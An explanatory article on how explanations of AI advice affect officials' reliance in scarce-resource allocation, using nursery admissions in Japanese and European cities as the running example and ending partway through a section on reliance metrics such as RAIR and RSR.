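# How Explanations Affect Reliance on AI Advice in High-Stakes Allocation Decisions, with Childcare Admissions as the Example

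## What an allocation decision is, and what AI advice and explanations add to it

An allocation decision determines who receives a scarce good, so one applicant's gain can be another's loss. Municipalities make these decisions when they fill nursery places, and homelessness services make them when they choose which household gets transitional housing rather than a bed in an emergency shelter. Many public bodies now give officials who make these decisions AI advice, meaning a recommendation, score or ranking that software produces, but the official makes the final decision. The advice often comes with an explanation, meaning information about why the system gave it. Agencies, legislators and many researchers have expected explanations to let officials tell good advice from bad.

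Childcare admissions are a simple example of the problem, because authorities often publish the rules and each child either gets a place or doesn't. But nobody appears to have run an experiment on how childcare officers use AI advice that comes with explanations. Most of the evidence comes from other allocation tasks and may not fully apply to childcare.

### Scarcity, policy and the person who bears the error

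Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, reduce the situation to a few symbols. There are N people in need and B units of the resource, B is smaller than N, and nobody can receive more than one unit. Policymakers sort the people into categories and rank the categories. The agency serves the highest category in full, moves to the next, and carries on until the units run out, often partway through what Moon and Guha call the cutoff category. Everyone above it gets a unit, everyone below it gets nothing, and the people inside it each have the same chance:

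chance = (B − number of people in higher categories) ÷ (number of people in the cutoff category)

If there are 100 nursery places, with 90 children in the higher categories and 40 in the cutoff category, the 40 children compete for the 10 remaining places and each has a 25% chance. If an officer then accepts wrong advice and moves a child from the bottom of the list into a top category, only nine places remain and the loss is shared among the 40 children, whose chances each drop to 22.5%. Where the authority ranks every child individually, the whole loss falls on the last child who would have got in.

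Here allocation parts company with, say, the reading of a medical scan. A radiologist who accepts a wrong reading harms the patient whose scan it was. An admissions officer who accepts a wrong score may harm a child whose own file contains no mistake at all, and whose parents could study the explanation of their own score for a week without finding anything amiss. (An authority can contain the damage by reserving a fixed share of places for each category. An extra child then costs only the other members of that category, as long as the authority does not move leftover places around.)

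The correct ranking also depends on policy, which can change. Koriyama City, in north-eastern Japan, raised the bonus for a child with a sibling already in a licensed nursery from 25 points to 160, and created a bonus of 160 for single-parent households with one child applying. This changed the correct order of the list even though the families' circumstances were the same. *Daycare Matching with Siblings* (Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami, 2026) simulated the change in sibling priority on the applications for 2025. Households applying for several children at once gained the equivalent of 1.2 km less commuting on average, while households applying for a child without siblings lost the equivalent of about 0.09 km. Average welfare in the model was highest with an even stronger sibling priority, which would have raised the rate of joint placement among the multi-child households from 76.6% to 85.2%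 and cut the admission rate of children without siblings from 77.1% to 75.6%. Two of the three authors work for CyberAgent, which supplies the city's matching software, but a supplier has little apparent reason to invent this trade-off. Someone has to decide how much priority siblings should get, and the information in the children's files doesn't determine that choice.

Officials sometimes have a standard of their own. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, describe caseworkers whose official instructions favour the most vulnerable household, but whose superiors judge them by outcomes, which favours helping the household that would benefit most. In their model, which assumes that vulnerability and benefit are unrelated, the two standards disagree in half of all comparisons between two households. A caseworker can then depart from the recommendation, which is usually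 called an override, but overrides use the same scarce resources. In records from St. Louis, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a form of housing when recent departures had freed places in it. The researchers reconstructed the rule they treated as the "recommendation" from these records, so the data do not show how caseworkers respond to advice on a screen. Whether such an override is a correction or an error depends on which standard applies, so anyone who claims that somebody followed "wrong" advice has to name the standard.

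### Software that decides, advises or drafts

Koriyama has used the ChilmAI system since 2025. It takes each family's priority score (the points total the city uses to rank applicants), the family's list of preferred nurseries and the number of places, and computes a stable matching, which is an assignment where no child is refused a preferred place that is empty or held by a child with lower priority. Kuno and colleagues describe extra constraints for siblings, but the principle is the same. The software applies rules that the city chose, so people mostly exercise judgement earlier, when they determine the facts and points that go into the calculation.

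Rotterdam trained a predictive model to select people on long-term social assistance for its officials to investigate, as Dutch municipalities must periodically re-examine these recipients. Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019 began with the model, which the city withdrew in 2021. The scarce resource was the investigators' time, and being selected was a burden rather than a benefit, but this was still an allocation decision in which officials with limited capacity acted on a ranked list. The model estimates something that the official cannot yet observe, and there is no table of points that defines the right score.

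Researchers dispute whether prediction belongs in allocation at all. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) contrasts work that stresses better targeting of limited resources with work that finds such systems fail at their stated goals, and with evidence that many life outcomes are hard to predict by any method. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) raises a more practical doubt. It compares improving a model with expanding the capacity to screen people, and finds that prediction is not always the most important part of the system.

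Nevada's employment agency has taken a different route and prepared a Google-run tool for unemployment appeals, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews the material from the hearing, checks the relevant law and drafts a ruling, which a referee must approve. Unemployment benefit is not rationed like a nursery place, so this is not strictly an allocation decision, but an authority could already use the same arrangement for hardship claims in childcare admissions.

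Officials expect the tool to produce a draft in five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it, followed by 10 to 30 minutes of human review. The contract requires nine in ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. If the tool only just met that requirement, one in ten drafts would be faulty, and referees would have to find the faulty ones by reading. The agency's entry for a government technology award, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), emphasises that referees keep full authority over the decision. This describes their legal position but is not evidence of how often they will use that authority. One state senator, describing what he expected, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

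Drafting tools may also make errors that are especially hard to check for, such as leaving out a relevant note that a caseworker who reads only the summary won't see. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace themes through a case but could not correctly pick out the notes relevant to a family's goals, especially as cases became more complex.

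### Five explanations of one file

Bunkyo Ward in Tokyo offers a convenient file. In a worked example in *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025), a study of fragmented matching markets, a hypothetical child has one parent in full-time work (10 points), another who works part time three days a week (6 points) and an address in the ward (5 points), which makes 21. Suppose that the last place at the nursery went to a child with 23. Software could explain the refusal in at least five ways:

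- A rule trace lists the published rules and the points each gave: 10 for the first parent's work, 6 for the second's, 5 for residence, total 21.
- A feature attribution lists how much each fact moved the score away from the average: the second parent's hours lowered it by 2, residence raised it by 0.5.
- A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the result: with the second parent in full-time work the total would have been 25, enough for a place.
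- An explanation by similar past cases shows the officer, for instance, three earlier families with the same hours and address, none of whom got a place.
- A narrative explanation puts the matter in running prose, now usually from a language model: "The family has a good claim, but since one parent works only part time, other households had a greater need for care."

An officer can check every line of the rule trace against a public table. The usefulness of the past cases depends on how someone defined "similar", and the phrase "a good claim" in the narrative doesn't match anything in the rules. All five explanations help only if they are faithful, meaning they show what determined the advice.

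The attribution figures need some arithmetic. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* (2023) describes the Japanese daycare score as a sum of the mother's basic score, the father's basic score and an adjustment for other circumstances. For an additive score of this kind the usual formula is

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

It appears in this form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used attribution method SHAP. To apply it to the Bunkyo child, we can simplify the rules to 2 points for each day a week that a parent works and 5 points for living in the ward, which gives the same points as above. We also assume that first parents work an average of five days a week and second parents four, and that nine in ten applicants live in the ward.

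| Fact in the file | Points under the rules | Average points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent works 5 days | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 | 2 × (5 − 5) = 0 |
| Second parent works 3 days | 2 × 3 = 6 | 8 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Family lives in the ward | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4.5 | 5 × (1 − 0.9) = +0.5 |
| Total | 21 | 22.5 | −1.5 |

The contributions add up to the child's score minus the average score, a property that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls efficiency. The points and the contributions that an officer might see are both correct, but they are very different. The first parent's job earned almost half of the points but has a contribution of zero, because every other applicant's first parent works as much. The second parent's job earned 6 points but has a contribution of −2. An officer could misread the −2 to mean that the ward deducts points for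 part-time work, which it does not.

For models that are not simple sums, Lundberg and Lee start from the average prediction, reveal the facts one at a time, record how far each moves the prediction, and average over all possible orders. The proof of the short formula in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) requires a linear model and statistically independent facts, but facts about families are seldom independent. If second parents who live outside the ward tend to work longer hours, then learning the address reveals something about the hours, and the credit has to be divided in some other way.

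Another mismatch is specific to allocation. The attribution compares the child with the average applicant, but admission depends on how the child compares with the last child admitted. In a year with fewer applicants, the same −1.5 would accompany an offer of a place. And if the child with 23 points should have had 20, the officer would have to open that child's file to find out, because even a good explanation of the refused child's score would not reveal the error.

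### Reliance, and when it goes wrong

Reliance means following the advice in the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes it from trust, which it treats as an attitude. An officer may have little trust in a system and still follow its advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, which requires the ability to tell them apart. An officer who accepts all of a hundred recommendations, ninety of them correct, will be right ninety times without having shown this ability.

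Much of the research borrows its set-up from older studies of human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then decides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces how researchers replaced the human advisor with AI, with a surge of studies around 2020. The goal has since changed. Previous research tried to get people to follow the advice as much as possible, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions. That aim makes sense if the advice is nearly always right, but it means that following wrong advice also counts as a success.

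### Why explanations might work as a safeguard

The software might have scored the child with 21 points from an old employment certificate, even though the second parent moved to full-time work in October. The correct total would then be 25, and the child should have a place. An officer who sees only "21, refuse" would have to recalculate the whole file to notice the error, and with hundreds of files she probably won't. If she also sees the line "second parent, part time, 6 points", she can compare it with the new certificate in the folder. The explanation lets her find the error without a full recalculation, using information the software lacked. Over many files, she may also learn where the system tends to make mistakes and check those parts more carefully.

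This is a good argument. It assumes that the new certificate is in the folder, but not that officers are unusually diligent or good at statistics. Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the advice, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Rule-based childcare scores are probably among the easier kinds of advice to verify. By contrast, a Rotterdam official who was told which facts made a recipient's score high could confirm them all and still not know whether the benefit was in order, because only the investigation could show that.

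The early literature on explainable AI paid little attention to this difference. Lundberg and Lee opened their paper by claiming that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". The problem they addressed was real, because the most accurate models had become too complex even for experts to interpret. But their user studies tested whether attributions agreed with human intuition, not whether people caught wrong predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists helping people understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of certainty, as one of two main kinds of remedy for over-reliance. The other is making people consider the evidence for themselves. European law also favors explanations. Buszydlik and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act permits opaque models and calls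 for adequate explanations of their decisions, and they expect explanations added after the fact to become the standard tool.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Common interventions, including explanations, improved it in seven experiments, made it worse in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so the results are weak evidence about experienced officials.

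Buszydlik and colleagues asked what explanations could have done in Rotterdam, under the most optimistic assumptions about how well they work. They identified five types of hazard and concluded that several major ones would have remained even with a model that anyone could read. For example, the model's bias against vulnerable groups probably came partly from its training data. The city had drawn on cases that experts had picked for investigation, so some groups may have been over-represented from the start. An official could not have seen this from the reasons for a single score.

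## How childcare places are allocated, and where AI advice can enter

In Japan, municipalities allocate places in licensed nurseries centrally. Parents apply to the municipality, officials give each family a priority score based on its circumstances, and staff or software then match children to places. In some European cities, nursery managers do the matching. This difference matters for reliance because AI advice can influence only the decisions that people still make.

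### One admission round in Koriyama

About 1,400 children apply in Koriyama each year. Parents who want a place in April, when the school year starts, apply the previous November. Before the deadline, the city publishes a rough indication of vacancies at each nursery, in three categories. Each family then submits its documents and ranks up to ten nurseries per child.

Parents who apply for several children at once also say whether all the children must attend the same nursery and whether the city may place some of them if it can't place all. The form has a free-text field for wishes that don't fit these options. City staff told Kuno and colleagues that, of the 128 households in their 2025 sample that applied for two children, only 2 used this field to state a more flexible preference.

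The city then calculates each family's priority score. Each parent who works at least 140 hours a month adds 200 points, and care by a parent on childcare leave adds 30, so a family with two such jobs and one parent on leave has 430. Many families have exactly this total. To separate them, the city applies further criteria, such as working hours and single-parent status, in a fixed order. A rule trace that stopped at the total could show 430 points for both a refused family and an admitted one, without explaining why the outcomes differed.

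Other municipalities use smaller numbers. *Strategic Waiting in Centralized Matching* describes a typical applicant in Bunkyo Ward:

10 (mother works) + 10 (father works) + 4 (lives in the ward) + 1 (does not yet use an accredited centre) + 1 (no grandparents nearby who could help) = 26

(The example in the previous section used a different description of the rules, in which the ward address counted for 5 points.) The application guide contains the table of points, so parents can do this sum themselves before they apply. Koriyama also publishes its detailed rules, but on a web page rather than in the guide for applicants.

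Bunkyo's matching procedure is simple enough to carry out by hand. The ward goes through the children from the highest score to the lowest and gives each child a place at the nursery their family ranked highest among those that still have places. If every nursery the family ranked is full, the child goes on the waiting list. The result is a stable matching, because the places a child missed can only have gone to children with higher priority.

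This simple procedure doesn't work when siblings must attend the same nursery. The city can't place one sibling without knowing whether the other will get in, and the other competes in a different age group against different children. Economists have known since the 1980s that a stable matching may not exist when applicants want joint placements. One very probably does exist in large systems where all nurseries use similar priorities. Koriyama's ChilmAI software searches for a stable matching by constraint programming, a method that looks for an assignment satisfying a list of conditions.

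The conditions use a cutoff for each age group at each nursery. If the group is full, the cutoff is the lowest score among the newly admitted children. Otherwise it is zero. A matching is stable if no family would prefer a different set of places at which each of its applying children reaches the cutoff. The software chooses the stable matching that places the most children, according to *「AIと経済学でもっとよくなる保育政策」について* (Moriwaki, 2026), slides by one of the researchers behind ChilmAI.

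An only child's refusal can be explained exactly by the child's score and the cutoff at each nursery on the list. For siblings, the explanation may also need the other child's result. A girl may reach the cutoff at a nursery and still be refused a place there because her brother missed the cutoff for his age group and their parents required one nursery for both. Families with this requirement account for 73% of the children in simultaneous applications.

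ChilmAI also has to fill in preferences that parents never stated. Suppose parents list nursery A and then nursery B for each of two siblings, and accept the children going to different nurseries. The system's designers assumed that these parents would rather have both children at B than one at A and one at B. This is a sensible guess, but a faithful explanation of the result would have to include it.

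Some nurseries run out of places even when a city has enough overall. In 2025 Koriyama had 1,518 vacant places for 1,422 applying children, yet just over half of the age groups at individual nurseries filled up, and 22% of the children without siblings got no place. An error in a child's score may therefore do no harm, or it may deprive another child of a place, depending on where the family applied.

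### Ana, Ben and Cem

An invented example shows how the harm travels. Nurseries X and Y have one place each, and three children apply.

| Child | Score | Ranking | Result if Cem has 24 points | Result if Cem has 27 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 | X, then Y | X | X |
| Ben | 26 | X, then Y | Y | No place |
| Cem | 24 or 27 | Y, then X | No place | Y |

Cem's application starts with 24 points, and his parents have enclosed a letter about their circumstances. A language model processes the letter and advises the officer to award 3 points for hardship. She agrees, so Cem moves ahead of Ben and takes the place at Y.

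If the hardship rule covers the family's situation, the advice was right and Ben had no claim to the place. Otherwise, Ben loses the place because of a mistake. The explanation given with the advice might read: "The letter describes a parent's long illness, which qualifies for 3 hardship points." The officer can check this against the letter and the rule, but the explanation doesn't mention Ben. Ben's parents could receive a fully accurate rule trace showing 26 points for him and a cutoff of 27 at Y.

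An audit of the matching software would find no fault either, because nobody with a lower recorded score than Ben holds a place he wanted. But Ben's correct score is 26, and he has no place while a child with 24 points has the one he wanted. Stability guarantees only that the software follows the recorded scores, whether or not they are correct.

The size of the error does not reliably predict the harm. One extra point for Cem would have changed nothing, 2 would have tied him with Ben, and 3 displaced Ben. A larger error can change several children's placements. If Cem's parents had ranked X first and the software had wrongly advised 5 points, Cem would have taken X with 29, Ana would have dropped to Y, and Ben would again have had no place.

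The officer can't see any of this when she reads the letter, because the matching comes after the scoring. The city could run the matching with and without the 3 points and show her the difference, but only once all the other files were complete. It would also have to consider whether an officer who knows which child will lose out can still judge the letter on its merits.

Ben's loss may last for more than a year. In the region of Madrid, a child who gets a place also gets absolute priority to stay in the following years, so parents try to secure a place as early as possible, in some cases before they want to use it (Atay and Romero-Medina, 2023, *Complementarities in Childcare Allocation under Priorities*). Under such a rule, if Cem were wrongly given a place in the first year, he would keep it until he left. Bunkyo partly compensates refused children when they reapply, with 1 point for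 having been on the waiting list and another for using a non-accredited centre in the meantime. Parents know this, and 30% of first-time applicants there list no safe option.

### Cities where a person makes the offer

In Kita-Match, a German system for allocating nursery places, software gives advice and the nursery director decides. WirtschaftsWoche described the system in 2021, after trials in Saerbeck, Greven and Kaiserslautern. Parents rank nurseries online, and each nursery states which criteria matter most to it, such as age, religion or a sibling already at the nursery. The software proposes the child who fits these criteria best, and the director may offer the place to that child or to one further down the list. Once the offers are in, the software gives each child the one their parents ranked highest, and the next round begins. Filling all the places usually takes six to ten rounds.

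Directors have this freedom because nurseries want groups with a workable mix of ages and sexes. If a group still lacks a four-year-old girl, the director can choose one who is third on the list. Because of this freedom, Kita-Match only halved the number of children treated unfairly in a trial allocation. Allocating places strictly by the criteria would have been fairest, but about a fifth of the nurseries would then have seen little reason to join a voluntary scheme, and the procedure only works reliably if every nursery in the town takes part.

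Kita-Match is probably closer than any of the Japanese systems to the situation that reliance experiments study. In each round, the director sees a ranked recommendation about an individual child and accepts or overrides it. An explanation of the ranking could be exact, because she supplied the criteria herself. But it would be hard to tell which of her overrides were errors. If she departs from the list to choose the four-year-old girl in third place, she may have a good reason or only an excuse, and there is no published table of points to check her decision against.

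Tallinn has abolished its kindergarten waiting lists, and kindergarten directors now offer the places. ERR News' *Families left in the dark after kindergarten waiting list scrapped* reports a ministry official's view that one family could spend several weeks considering offers from three kindergartens while another has none. The law makes the city responsible for finding each child a place two months before the date the parents requested. A central AI recommendation might even out the offers, and without a ranked list, it might also strongly influence the directors.

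Sofia allocates childcare places by points. For the 2026 admissions, according to 24 Chasa, a permanent or current address in the city earns 8 points if it has not changed for three years, 5 points for one to three years, and 3 points for less than a year. The city used to treat the two kinds of address differently, which favoured homeowners over tenants. For the youngest children, the city uses the address of the parent with whom the child is registered. A computer can take all of this information from a register, and a rule trace can reproduce the calculation exactly.

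Sofia has also set aside places for 909 children with chronic illnesses and 645 with special educational needs. Points for residence depend on dates, but eligibility for these places depends on a medical or educational assessment. An error in that assessment would deprive another child with an illness or special needs of a place.

### Steps that a rule trace covers, and steps that need judgement

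The steps of a points system differ in how completely an explanation can account for them.

| Step | What settles it | What an explanation can give the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Points for work, address and siblings | A published table | Each rule and its points, exactly |
| Ties | A fixed order of criteria | The first criterion on which two children differ |
| Matching | Recorded scores and ranked lists | The cutoff at each nursery on the family's list |
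| Checking of documents | Comparison with the originals | The line from which the software took each fact |
| Hardship and free text | An official's reading of a general rule | Reasons that she has to weigh for herself |
| Special needs | Interviews and specialists' opinions | An estimate, with approximate reasons |

So far, cities have mostly automated the third row. Koriyama City's *公告第220号* (2024) is a tender notice for an "AI" selection system to run from November 2024 to October 2027. Kiyosu City's *保育所入所ＡＩ選考システムについて*, from about 2020, is a plan under which staff would continue to check applications and assign points, and software would then make the selection. Officers don't have to decide case by case whether to believe the output of such software, just as they don't with a spreadsheet. The errors worth studying occur before the matching or in the design of the rules.

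Most of the work also comes before the matching. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting's *保育所等の入所にかかる利用調整に関する調査研究* (2025) surveyed Japan's municipalities about admissions for April 2024, and 1,377 (79%) responded. Staff said the heaviest burdens were checking applications and chasing missing information, typing paper forms into a system, advising parents on documents, calculating points, assigning children to nurseries and sending out the results. The researchers had expected them to name delicate human tasks, such as interviews and support for families without a place.

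Any authority that buys software to save time will therefore want to use it on the documents first. Suppose a program extracts working hours from employment certificates and records 142 hours a month where the certificate has 124. In Koriyama, this error would put the parent over the 140-hour threshold and earn the full 200 points. A rule trace would show "142 hours, 200 points", which describes the calculation accurately but relies on the wrong hours. The officer can catch the error by opening the certificate, and a link to the right line would help her do it in seconds. Circumstances can also change after parents apply. In *入所申込書類提出後の流れについて*, a leaflet for families who apply during the year, Koriyama City asks parents to phone if their work or household changes, because this can affect their priority.

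Whether she opens it depends partly on how busy she is. In 68% of surveyed municipalities, only one person had main responsibility for admissions at the busiest time, and about a fifth assigned no one to help. Nearly half reported that overtime at the peak rose by about 20 hours or more compared with periods without admissions work, and 16% reported a rise of 40 hours or more. Staff this busy may not check advice that is usually right.

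Decisions about children who need special support require the most judgement. These children are a small share of applicants. Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting found in interviews that their cases often require a meeting with the family and coordination with specialists, and that some municipalities settle them before the main round. According to its leaflet, Koriyama requires parents to bring the child to their first-choice nursery for an interview, where staff check the child's physical and mental development. The application cannot proceed without this interview.

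Software could also advise here, for instance by estimating from the file how much support a child will need. But no table defines the correct estimate, and as with Rotterdam's risk scores, an officer could confirm every fact behind it without learning whether it was right. The nursery also has its own interest in the estimate. Moriwaki's slides mention that some municipalities stop assigning any children to a nursery that refuses a disabled child, which suggests that refusals are a concern.

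Advice based on hardship letters is harder to check than advice based on certificates, but easier to check than estimates of support. The officer can check that the letter contains the facts the software attributes to it, but can less easily judge whether those facts amount to hardship under the rule. None of the cities described here is known to use a language model to assess these letters, so the advice about Cem remains hypothetical. Koriyama has little reason to use one for its free-text field, since staff can read two requests without help.

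Advice can also enter before anyone opens a file, when a city sets its points table. Before Koriyama revised its sibling points, the researchers found that siblings who wanted the same nursery were less likely to get a place than single applicants with the same score. They simulated different bonuses, and in Moriwaki's account the gap disappeared at about 180 points. The city chose 160, and 200 for siblings of the same age who apply together. In its announcement, the city credited the trial with finding a value that was fair to families with and without siblings, and a child welfare subcommittee approved the change in October 2023. Kuno and colleagues show how much such a decision can change where a score ranks. A score of 430 was at the 57th percentile of applicant households in 2023 and at the 39th in 2024. If officials accept a poor recommendation about the points table, they repeat the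 error in every file, and each rule trace will show it as the rule.

### The Nursery dataset

Researchers who want a childcare example usually use the Nursery dataset, available since 1997 from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of test data. The dataset originated in a real admissions problem. In the 1980s, nursery schools in Ljubljana had more applicants than places, and rejected families often wanted an objective explanation. Vladislav Rajkovič, Marko Bohanec and colleagues worked with experts to build a model that ranked the applications. It combined three broad considerations: the parents' employment and the child's present care, the family's structure and finances, and the family's social and health situation.

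The dataset is a printout of this model, and it contains no actual applications. Eight facts describe each family: the parents' occupation (3 possible values), present childcare (5), form of the family (4), number of children (4), housing (3), finances (2), social conditions (3) and health (3). The dataset lists every combination exactly once:

3 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 12,960 rows

The model assigns each row to one of five classes. A third of the rows (4,320) are "not recommended", all because of a single value of the health attribute. Only two rows are "recommended". The two highest classes, "priority" and "special priority", contain 4,266 and 4,044 rows.

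This makes the dataset a good test of whether an explanation is faithful. The rules behind the verdicts are known, so a researcher can train an opaque model on the rows, generate explanations and compare them with those rules. The dataset could also supply case files for a laboratory task in which every piece of advice is clearly right or wrong.

The dataset is much weaker as a picture of admissions. Its rows represent possible families, and a rare combination of facts counts as much as a common one. A feature attribution that compares a child with the "average applicant" would therefore use the average of all the possible combinations. The eight facts are also statistically independent because of how the dataset was built. The short attribution formula requires this independence, so attributions may look more reliable on this dataset than on an officer's actual files.

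The dataset also leaves out the allocation itself. It has no number of places, no ranked lists of nurseries and no order within a class, so if a town had 1,000 places, the data would give no way to choose among the 4,044 rows with special priority. A wrong verdict on one row does not affect any other. The dataset also has no letters or certificates to check, and no record of what officials did with the model's advice.

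### What can stand in for the missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment on how childcare officers use explained advice, and the closest studies involve other people. Survey experiments have asked citizens how fair they find automated public decisions, including those about daycare places. Moriwaki describes a trial in Shibuya Ward, Tokyo, that tested maps showing which nurseries were easier to get into. Volunteers from the ward's staff and from CyberAgent, the company behind ChilmAI, acted as parents choosing nurseries. All of them used childcare or planned to.

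The gap is a little surprising, because a points system makes the experiment fairly easy to design, though it might be harder to find a city willing to learn the result. A city could take old files with verified scores, plant errors in some of the recommendations, show a rule trace to half the officers, and count how many errors each group caught. The points table would supply the correct answers.

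The task in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) resembles childcare admissions in the format of the file and the aim of helping those in greatest need. Paid online participants looked at tables of data about university students and predicted who was likely to drop out, with the stated aim of directing extra support to those who needed it most. In each of 15 cases, they gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Unlike in admissions, the participants were not professionals, they judged the students one at a time, and the right answer was a future event that nobody could look up in a table. In a preliminary laboratory study, people got slightly less than 70% of the cases right.

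*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, is closer to childcare admissions in other ways, because it involves professionals who make decisions about real children under limited capacity. But they judge risk, whereas an admissions officer adds up points for working hours.

The relevance of each of these studies therefore depends on the step. For certificates and points, the most relevant experiments are those in which an explanation lets people check the advice against something they can see. An officer estimating a child's need for support is in much the same position as someone predicting which student will drop out. Assessing a hardship letter involves some of both problems, and an experiment that treats each case separately will also miss the effect on Ben.

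## How reliance on advice is measured

An authority would learn little about whether its officers rely too much on AI advice by asking them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied more on the system followed its advice more often, but stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Counting how often officers agree with the software is also a poor measure of reliance, because an officer who had already decided to refuse a child can agree with advice to refuse without relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, add an ethical reason to distinguish agreement from reliance, since it matters whether wrong advice led someone to give up a right answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

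To measure reliance on advice, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without it. Most now use a two-step procedure: participants record a decision, then see the advice and may revise their answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) is a typical example. In one of its tasks, online participants read a short profile and predicted whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence, read the AI's prediction with a written explanation, ticked the facts mentioned in the explanation to show that they had read it, and answered again.

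### Switches, RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice were the same. If the person then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whose judgement she used, and if she changes it, she isn't following the advice. Three measures describe the remaining cases. The switch rate, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the switch fraction, ignores who was right:

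switch rate = switches to the software's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

The two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced separate right advice from wrong advice. RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance:

RAIR = switches to right advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right first answers kept ÷ cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

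A person who scored 100% on both measures would correct her own mistake whenever the software had the right answer, and the software's mistakes would never mislead her. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical goal, because some of the software's errors follow no pattern anyone could spot.

In an invented example of how the measures work, an officer answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 files, such as whether a family's letter meets the hardship rule. Without advice, she is right on 70 of them. The software is right on 80, and its mistakes are independent of hers. Both are then right on 56 files (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the officer on 14, only the software on 24, and neither on 6. The two therefore give the same answer on 62 files (56 + 6) before she sees any advice.

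Suppose we could compare how she would judge the same files with the advice alone and with an explanation added. In both cases, she keeps her initial answer whenever the advice agrees with it.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (out of 24) | 12 | 18 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice (out of 14) | 10 | 5 |
| Harmful switches (out of 14) | 4 | 9 |
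| All switches (out of 38) | 16 | 27 |
| RAIR | 50% | 75% |
| RSR | 71% | 36% |
| Final answers that agree with the software | 78 | 89 |
| Final answers that are correct | 78 | 79 |

With the explanation, the officer corrected six more of her own mistakes but gave up five more right answers, so she decided one more file correctly. RAIR and RSR show both changes. A manager who looked only at the last row would see just the gain of one file and call the explanation a small success.

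### More acceptance or better discrimination

An explanation can raise accuracy by making people more willing to accept advice in general, or by helping them tell right advice from wrong. To separate the two effects, we can compare how often the officer switches when the advice is right (RAIR) with how often she switches when it is wrong (100% minus RSR). With the explanation, the first rate rises from 50% to 75% and the second from 29% to 64%, so the gap between them narrows from 21 percentage points to 11. She has therefore become more willing to accept advice in general, but worse at telling right advice from wrong.

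Her accuracy rose anyway because the software was right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. When the software is right that often, almost anything that pushes her towards accepting its advice will help a little, even an explanation with no useful content. If she had accepted every recommendation, she would have got 80 files right, more than in either version of the example. An officer who switched at random would get about 74 files right on average with 16 switches, and about 77 with 27. By choosing where to switch, our officer got about four more files right than random switching would have without the explanation, but only about two more with it.

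*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on used-car prices designed around this distinction. Some participants saw whether the AI's assessment of the photos agreed with its assessment of the technical details. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. If people followed the advice more when they saw agreement, they were therefore accepting more advice without any evidence that it was more accurate. They did follow it more, and written explanations also increased acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

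A high RSR can reflect reluctance to change one's mind as well as an ability to recognise wrong advice. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw advice without an explanation kept 72% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, and the researchers concluded that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. But these participants also kept 70% of their wrong answers when the advice was right, which suggests that they were mostly reluctant to change their minds. When an explanation highlighted the influential words, participants gave up 31% of their right answers after wrong advice and 39% of their wrong answers after right advice, compared with 28% and 30% without the explanation. This looks like a modest improvement in telling right advice from wrong, although the rise in RAIR was only just statistically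 significant.

Even the gap between the two rates needs careful interpretation, because RAIR comes from cases the person first got wrong and RSR from cases she first got right. If she tends to feel less sure when she is wrong, she will switch more readily in the RAIR cases whatever the advice says, and the gap will partly measure how well she can tell when she is wrong.

### The decision-theoretic framework

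Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by hindsight. Suppose the software is right on 95% of files of a certain kind, and the officer on half of them. If she follows advice that turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, even though she made a sensible choice. Guo and colleagues credit Fok and Weld with distinguishing "outcome-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the advice was correct, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether the officer or the software could be expected to do better.

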